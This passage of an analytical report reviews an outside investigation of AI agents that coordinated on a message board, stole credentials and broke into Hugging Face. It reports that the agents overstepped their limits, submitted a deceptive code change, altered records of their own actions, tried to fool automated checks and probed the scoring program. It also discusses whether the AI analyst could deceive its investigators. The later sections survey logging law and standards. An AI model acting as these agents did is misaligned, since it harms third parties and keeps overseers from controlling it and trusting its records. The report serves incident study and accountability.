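| An agent first runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The agreement is encouraging, but the two reports are not fully independent, since the investigators took some technical details of the attack from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face. The reports also disagree on how many working credentials the agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues counted two, while OpenAI counted 14, and neither report explains the difference.

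### Gaps in the record

Action recoverability was high in the transcripts because, unlike the travel company's log, they recorded the content of each action as well as its type. But the agents ran in containers (isolated computing environments) that sometimes reset and erased recent history, and some transcripts break off early. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. One agent found messages under its own name that it did not remember sending, because a reset had erased that part of its run. The messages survived on the server, so an auditor could recover them there even though the transcript had lost them.

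The records covered agents' starts and stops even less well. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they don't know why it happened. They also did not establish how the agents had planned to submit their answers. If the program that launched the agents had logged every start and stop with a reason, an auditor could have learned within minutes why the agents stopped.

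OpenAI estimates that the copied part of the server held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through that server. The investigators had a similar impression but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services. As with Audita, the investigators can't fully clear an agent that seems not to have taken part, because some communication was not recorded.

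To attribute responsibility, the investigators relied on names that the agents had chosen for themselves, although any agent could post under any name. They were unsure at first whether a name always referred to the same agent, but once they could trace nearly every message to a transcript, they were satisfied that it usually did. On 13 July, one agent posted under another's name by mistake, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. The signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who that holder was. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

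Evidence integrity was the weakest property. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had altered part of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious tests of this kind but concede that they could have missed subtler cases. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, and neither report says that they do.

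Agents could also have altered the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the server before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they consider serious alteration unlikely. However, they had no transcripts from after 13 July, when the agents' access was greatest. They also had to take OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

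### GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor

Three people could not have read the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, though OpenAI redacted the exact lengths. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, the collection came to about two billion words, which would take one person around 65 years to read full-time. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, a model could process the same amount in under seven minutes.

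The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents used about $400,000 of free credits and wrote well over a thousand pages. They often managed trees of sub-agents, so one multi-agent system was examining another.

Much of the work consisted of 12 sweeps. In each one, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack or trying to warn a human. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote a report. The investigators read the reports and checked some of the passages themselves. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps.

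The sweeps produced both false positives and false negatives. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. People can easily remove the false positives from a list of ten, but they can't correct for cases the model never lists. An early sweep for deception missed the altered records, which the investigators noticed only in follow-up work. A new sweep designed to find them identified 96 transcripts but still missed some, including one from the agent that had started the message board. An AI auditor, like a human one, is more likely to find a violation when told what to look for.

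Other mistakes were cruder. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They expect their report contains others they haven't caught.

#### Taking the agents' side

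GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a misleading description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent, running the same model, review the case. Its review was more biased, suggesting that the first analysis agent had been too harsh because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

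This matters most for findings that are favorable to the agents. Both reports conclude that the agents tried to fool automated checks but seldom tried to deceive people. That may be true, but the reports would probably say the same if the analyst had given every agent the benefit of the doubt, and Wijk and colleagues say that their scans can't rule out stronger examples. The counts of messages and files are much more reliable, because fairly simple programs produced them and a person can check the rules those programs used.

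The investigators could not rule out that their analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, deliberately deceived them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so it had already joined other agents in work it knew was out of bounds. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have. Having a model from another developer read a sample of the transcripts would reduce this doubt. Planting a few transcripts with known misconduct would also help, by showing how much the analyst overlooks.

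Still, Wijk and colleagues judge that the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. The amount of reading involved supports that judgment for a six-day investigation, though not necessarily for a longer one. By the end, the investigators were the bottleneck. They had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the 12 sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. More investigators, rather than more credits, would have helped with this.

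The arrangement also made the investigators dependent on the company they were investigating. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against cyber misuse hindered the analysis until OpenAI provided a version without them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' speed limit tenfold over the three visits. OpenAI helped generously both times, but investigators who need such favours are in a weak position if the company becomes less willing to grant them.

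### What the agents wanted

Both reports attribute much of what happened to the impossible tasks, and OpenAI has good figures to support this. Its version of the benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

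The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions to the tasks, and early press coverage gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers, but they did not use it because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained the wrong way.

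The investigators' explanation is more convincing, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. But it relies on the agents' written reasoning, and for most agents, only GPT-5.6 Sol had read that reasoning in full. A better test would be to give the same model the same tasks, tell it that nobody would check how it got its answers, and see whether the agents still looked for information about the scorer.

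The investigators could not run this test. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it put the best evidence about causes out of reach. In a related experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. This result is useful for preventing a repeat, but it does not show what the agents were trying to achieve in July.

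### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The table follows its own account.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
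| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another security alert pointed to ExploitGym | Stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

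The most informative alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the responders correctly worked out what was happening. A better log would not have changed the outcome, because the people who already had the information did not think it serious enough to stop the run. OpenAI says the significance of the message board was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

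It is harder to say whether the on-call staff made a mistake by OpenAI's standards, because OpenAI's report does not quote any rule in force on 27 June for when a test must stop. The company is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. A future auditor could also check staff's actions against OpenAI's new procedure, under which on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

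OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and it is easier to design a monitor that catches a known incident than one that catches a future incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run.

The server repair in July left the investigators with less evidence. OpenAI told them that the new installation started without the old messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so those messages may still exist, but the investigators saw none of the board activity between 26 June and 6 July and only one transcript from before the rebuild. For that period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. Everything in the table is also OpenAI's own account, because the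 agreement did not allow the investigators to assess how the company had handled the incident.

### How independent were the investigators?

In late July, METR listed what outside investigators need after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which readers can compare with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
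|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week of the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing; training was out of scope |
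| Ideally, experiments with parts of the training data removed | Nothing |

OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions, one of which it had requested. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. As a result, only OpenAI has described how the behaviour arose in training, and it reports that serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model.

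OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others. Some redactions prevent readers from checking the results. For instance, OpenAI redacted the method used to estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

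Critics objected that three people with six days and a narrow list of questions could not investigate an incident of this size. They also objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge agents that ran partly on the same model, saying this would fail badly if the models were conspiring. Their most serious complaint was that a company that can edit the report and decline to invite the investigators next time has influence over them, even if it never uses those powers. Some critics praised the investigators' work and blamed only OpenAI's terms. They wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as air crash investigators, guaranteed by law if necessary.

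The investigators acknowledge in the report that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They also say OpenAI was forthcoming, invited them back twice and supplied more data when they found the first sets incomplete.

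Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. The findings on what happened between 8 and 13 July seem trustworthy, since the investigators tested their data, published its weaknesses and corrected their own mistakes between drafts. A company trying to hide something would be unlikely to replace a collection containing 30% of the activity with one containing over 90%. But good data on seven questions can't make up for the questions that nobody outside OpenAI was allowed to ask, including how the June alert was handled. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence, the arrangement comes closest to the third of four grades, a review by a separate organisation that the company pays. It was better than that grade because METR took no fee, but it fell short of the highest because the investigators had no enforceable rights.

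### How far one case can be generalised

Outsiders reconstructed a week of activity by about 1,200 agents and estimated how much of it they had missed, so such an investigation is possible. One case can't show how often it would succeed. Nobody can calculate how accurate this investigation was either, because, unlike a benchmark, it has no reference record of what really happened.

Some conditions were unusually favorable to the investigators. One company owned the machines, stored the agents' full reasoning and could hand over everything in one place. The agents wrote in something close to English, on a server that happened to keep their messages. If the travel company's agents had belonged to four suppliers, an investigator would have had to ask each one for its logs, and few customers with a complaint could obtain $400,000 of computing. But the investigation was also unusually hard in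 other ways, because there were thousands of agents, OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards for the test, and many of them had a motive to alter their records. A smaller system doing office work might be much easier to audit.

This incident also became known partly because the victim noticed it and announced it publicly. Similar behaviour in May drew little attention until OpenAI went back to look for it, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common such behaviour is.

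Other auditors can easily copy the test of coverage. An auditor who receives a selection of transcripts from the audited company can draw a random sample from another record, such as a mail server or a payment system, and count how many entries the transcripts account for. On the second visit to OpenAI, a sample with just 15 relevant messages was enough to show that most of the evidence was missing.

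## Rules and standards: who must keep records, and for whom

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could read only the records that OpenAI had kept and agreed to share. A law can require companies to keep such records and share them. The laws, official guidelines and draft standards below are good evidence of what governments and engineers want companies to record. They don't show that those records would be good enough, because none comes with a test of whether an auditor could reach a verdict from a log that only meets its requirements.

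### The EU's logging duty

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The record-keeping duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring and health insurance pricing among the uses covered, along with safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts.

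The table combines the wording of the Act in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) with the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
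| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act just before then. *Article 12* now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to the products. Legal 500 notes that these dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the technical standards are late. A system already on the market by its date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A company could therefore launch its agents in November 2027, keep the design unchanged and never have to keep logs under the Act. Few companies leave their agents unchanged for long, but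 it is unclear whether a new model or tool would count as a significant change.

The travel company probably has no logging duty under the Act, because sending emails about changed bookings is not a high-risk use. Data protection law would still apply to the leaked medical note. But suppose the company used the same four agents to screen job applicants, and one applicant's medical note ended up in an email to another. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the system would need a log.

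Article 12 is much less clear about what the log must contain. The log has to cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

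| Auditor's question about the email | What Article 12 requires |
|---|---|
| Did the system disclose someone's medical details? | Probably an entry for the email, but not necessarily its text |
| Did a person approve the exact wording? | Nothing specific |
| Which agent put the note in the shared workspace, and which agent read it? | Nothing specific |
| Through which agents did the original request pass? | Nothing specific |
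| Has anybody altered the log? | Nothing specific |

A provider that recorded all of this would comply, but one with a log as sparse as the travel company's might comply too. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, reads the Act much the same way. He notes that providers must also document how the system's components feed into each other and keep that description for ten years. This description shows an auditor how the agents were supposed to work together, but not what passed between them on the day of the email. In the TraceElephant experiment, such a description helped little on its own.

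*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act prescribes outcomes rather than technical designs. This is sensible for fast-changing software, provided that a technical standard supplies the details. But Mahale found that the Commission's request for a logging standard lists no log contents of its own. The Commission asks the standards bodies to cover the elements of Article 12, which is the text that needed explaining. They have drafted a standard, and the public enquiry on it ended on 20 August 2026. The draft, which is not public, may still answer the questions in the table.

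Even with a detailed log, an auditor would still have to decide what "the cause" of a bad outcome means. Mahale simulated a four-step chain in which one step retrieves information and a later tool call acts on it. A rule that defines the cause as the point where the outcome became inevitable selected the tool call in all 60 runs, while a rule that defines it as the step whose own action made the most difference selected the retrieval in 52 of them. For the email, the first rule might select the mail agent and the second the records agent. Both answers are defensible, so a company that reports a cause needs to state which definition it used.

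### When the agents belong to several companies

The Act's rules on documentation and logs do not use the words "agent", "multi-agent" or "orchestration", according to Mahale. They treat a chain of models and tools as one AI system with one provider and one deployer.

Suppose the company in the recruitment example built the planner and the records agent, and rented the drafting agent and the mail agent from two suppliers. If it put the system to use under its own name, it would probably be both provider and deployer. But it must keep only the logs "under its control", and the mail supplier's logs are on the supplier's servers. That supplier may have no duty to keep them, because a general-purpose mail agent is not a recruitment system. The company could then comply with the Act even though nobody had to keep a record of what the mail agent rejected, received and sent.

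Under another article, a company counts as the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it or gives it a new high-risk purpose. This determines who has the provider's duties, but it does not help an auditor establish what happened in a particular run. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* argues that several agents can share a decision in such a way that no single log contains all of it. The auditor then has to combine logs from organisations whose clocks and identifiers may differ.

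The company could close much of this gap with contracts that require each supplier to keep its logs and hand them over after a complaint. This works if the company chose its suppliers in advance, but not if the planner picks agents from an online marketplace during the run.

*Right to History* (2026) considers the opposite case, in which a person runs an agent on their own computer and no provider holds the log. The paper describes this person as provider, deployer and overseer. That is doubtful for private use, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The description better fits someone who uses the agent for work, such as a self-employed accountant. The paper proposes giving users a right to a complete, tamper-evident record of what agents do on their machines. This right would also help private individuals, whom the Act's logging duties mostly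 leave out.

### Who may see the logs

From the new dates, a national authority can demand access to a provider's logs if it gives its reasons. It can also examine documentation and training data, but it can see source code only if these prove insufficient. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the Omnibus strengthened the European AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models. The Office can inspect companies, compel them to produce information, and fine them up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day a violation continues.

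These are enforceable rights, which the investigators of the OpenAI incident did not have. But they belong to public authorities, so they do not entitle an independent auditor, a journalist or the passenger's lawyer to a log. Even an authority can read only what the provider chose to record.

Article 86 instead entitles anyone harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output to an explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A separate article requires providers to investigate serious incidents. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in ways that could hinder a later search for the causes. This restriction is valuable because repairs can destroy evidence, as when OpenAI rebuilt its server and left investigators with fewer messages to examine.

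Mahale argues that both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, so for 16 months companies must explain decisions and investigate incidents without having to keep logs. But according to *Article 113*, which sets the dates, the Omnibus also postponed the section that defines high-risk systems. A company could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so it owes no explanation before then. Whichever reading is right, a rejected applicant who asks for an explanation this year may find that the company has nothing to base one on.

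### Singapore's division of duties and Australia's criteria

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more specific about what to record, though it has no legal force. More than 100 people from AI companies, universities and government institutes in 13 countries contributed to it around a meeting in May 2026. One of its ten principles for agents is auditability, and it divides the work as follows:

- **Agent developers** build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, results and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Developers also build a way for users to inspect what an agent did for them.
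- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts.
- **Whoever operates the orchestration layer** keeps the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations.

The travel company runs the planner, which is its orchestrator, so it would have both of the last two duties. This division makes it clear that the company, as the planner's operator, should have kept the responsibility chain from breaking at the mail agent.

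However, the orchestrator's operator still has no power to obtain a supplier's logs and may not be able to fulfil this duty without them. It is also unclear how the duty would apply to agents that organise themselves, as agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act clearly requires only that logging be automatic. The view that regulators are converging on logs that are also tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions therefore overstates what the EU requires.

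Australia focuses on who is accountable rather than on how companies divide the technical work. The Australian Government's addendum on agents requires government agencies to make a human accountable for an agentic system's outcomes, even when several agents produced them. Agencies must also maintain human oversight and explain how the system reaches its decisions. They should monitor the whole system, including third-party agents and tools. If the travel company were an Australian agency, it would have to make a person accountable for the email even if the mail agent belonged to a supplier.

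The addendum also covers shared memory, which the Singapore principle on auditability does not mention. Under the addendum, agencies "should" decide what agents may store and for how long, make the memory auditable, and capture the prompts that agents write for each other, along with inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. An agency that did all this could probably trace the medical note from the records agent to the drafting agent, but none of it is required. Even under the compulsory criteria, many of the detailed measures appear in lists of what compliance "may include".

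Agents are also subject to the Australian Government's general technical standard for AI, which requires agencies to make their systems auditable from end to end. Its suggested measures include recording who changed a system, on what authority and why. Such a record might identify the person who made the assistance field compulsory in the email template. Under the standard, auditors should also be independent and free of conflicts of interest. However, it lets agencies choose whether to capture inputs and outputs, and without that content nobody can compare the approved email with the one the system sent.

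### Draft internet standards

Organisations can combine their logs only if they use compatible formats. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a common architecture in their May 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

In this architecture, the user's software, each agent, and each tool or outside service keep their own records. They pass along an "audit context" with every request, containing an identifier for the run, references to earlier events, and the identity of whoever is acting and, where relevant, of the person or organisation they act for. The draft defines four types of record, shown here with examples from the travel company.

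| Record type | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | The employee approves the first draft |
| Action | What happened at the point where an action took effect | The mail tool sends the second version |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and with what limits | The planner assigns the sending to the mail agent |
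| Authorization transition | Changes in permission, such as a new approval, a narrower scope or an expiry | The approval lapses when the text changes |

The last type addresses the fault that ordinary logs handle worst. The travel company treated an email as either approved or not. In the draft, authority can change during a run, and an auditor can work out which authority was in force at any moment. The company would still need a rule that an approval lapses when the email's text changes, because a record format cannot supply one.

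Tools and services record the request they receive, not the agent's description of it. If the shared workspace counted as a tool, its records would show which agent wrote the medical note and which read it. The draft also keeps the record store separate from the agents, so that an outsider does not have to rely on an agent's own account.

Two optional services offer more assurance. Attestation gives evidence of which software produced a record and in what environment. A transparency log proves that the record existed at a certain time and that nobody has since changed it. Neither stops an agent from making a false report, so records from both sides of each handoff would still be useful.

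Companies can't yet treat any of this as an agreed standard. The draft is a first version that expires on 19 November 2026 unless replaced, and the IETF allows people to cite it only as work in progress. It is intended to be "informational", so publication would not make it a standard. It also relies on other unfinished work, including Verifiable Agent Conversations, a separate draft that may supply the format for dialogues between users and agents.

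### Can a log identify the company that should pay?

On the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan argues that liability law assumes a single AI system with a known developer. For example, California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. If three companies' agents contributed to the harm, the statute does not specify how to divide responsibility among them.

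Suppose that company X built the travel company's planner, which chose company Y's drafting agent and company Z's mail agent during the run. Srinivasan explains why three familiar legal routes become difficult:

- **Component parts.** The law distinguishes between the maker of a part and the company that assembles the product. It expects someone to have chosen the parts in advance, whereas X never specified that its planner would use Y and Z.
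- **Authority.** An employer can be liable for what its staff do on its behalf. To apply this rule to agents, a court must find someone who authorised the act, but no person selected the mail agent.
- **Joint wrongdoers.** Several companies can be liable for the same harm, but the court needs to know what each one contributed. Without a record of each handoff, the passenger would find this almost impossible to prove.

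Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff, with the agent's instructions, its output and the name of its developer. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because otherwise even a perfect log could not connect the harmful act to a company. An entry might read "mail-agent-7 sent the email" without showing that Z built mail-agent-7.

This argument is sound for agents that meet for the first time during a run, but it matters less in ordinary cases. The passenger already knows to complain to the travel company, because it sent the email. If the travel company has a contract with Z, it also knows who built the mail agent. Verified identity would be most useful to the travel company if it compensated the passenger and then wanted to recover the money from a supplier it had never heard of.

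A court would also need to know more than the agent's identity. That would show that Z's agent sent the email, but not that Z was at fault, since the agent may have followed its instructions exactly. A stolen key could even make the wrong company appear responsible. The Singapore Consensus addresses some of this in a separate principle on traceable identity, under which agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what, and cloud platforms make stolen credentials useless elsewhere.

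Srinivasan's third proposal is for legislators to decide how to divide liability when agents combine without a person's approval. They could presume that the orchestrator's developer, X, is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This might improve record-keeping more than a detailed logging rule would, because X would need good evidence of what the other agents did to rebut the presumption. But it could be unfair to X if Y and Z held that evidence and refused to release it, so the presumption would work best alongside a duty to share logs.

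### Objections to compulsory records

The most influential objection in Europe has been cost. The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that late standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly provided more time without fixing the problem.

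Logging probably accounts for little of the cost of compliance, because it seems to add little delay and need little storage. The larger costs are likely to be legal advice, documentation and staff time for human review. Vague rules add to these costs because each company must decide for itself whether its system is high-risk, whether it is the provider or the deployer, and what to log. A short list of compulsory log fields could be cheaper to follow than Article 12.

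Privacy is a more serious objection, because a complete log duplicates personal data. The Act partly addresses this by letting data protection law override the six-month minimum. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a deletion policy in its record-keeping checks, so that companies keep only the records they need. Proposals for better evidence, however, tend to increase retention. Mahale's specification would have companies keep records for ten years, and he concedes that he has not analysed whether this is compatible with data protection law.

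Companies could reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. For example, they could delete the text of routine emails after six months but keep the approvals, delegations and hashes for longer. An auditor could still trace the chain of responsibility in an old case but could no longer judge the wording of the emails. The remaining records could still identify people, so access to them would have to be limited.

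**Paper compliance** means meeting the letter of a rule without achieving its purpose. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that companies point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention, and show what happened when the system misbehaved. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every agent action to a person satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. An employee who has to approve hundreds of trivial steps a day will soon stop reading them.

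Logs can fail in the same way. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) holds that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that oversight was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors can fail to show confusion about who was supposed to do what, or whether anyone really exercised oversight. The travel company's log, for instance, showed an approval but not which text the employee had seen.

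This argument supports better rules more than it supports having none, since even a thin log gives an investigator somewhere to start. Regulators could test the records directly instead of reading policy documents. They could choose a few sent emails at random and ask the company to show, within a day, who approved the exact text of each one and where its information came from. The travel company would fail on the first email, but it would learn about the gap in its records before a customer complained.
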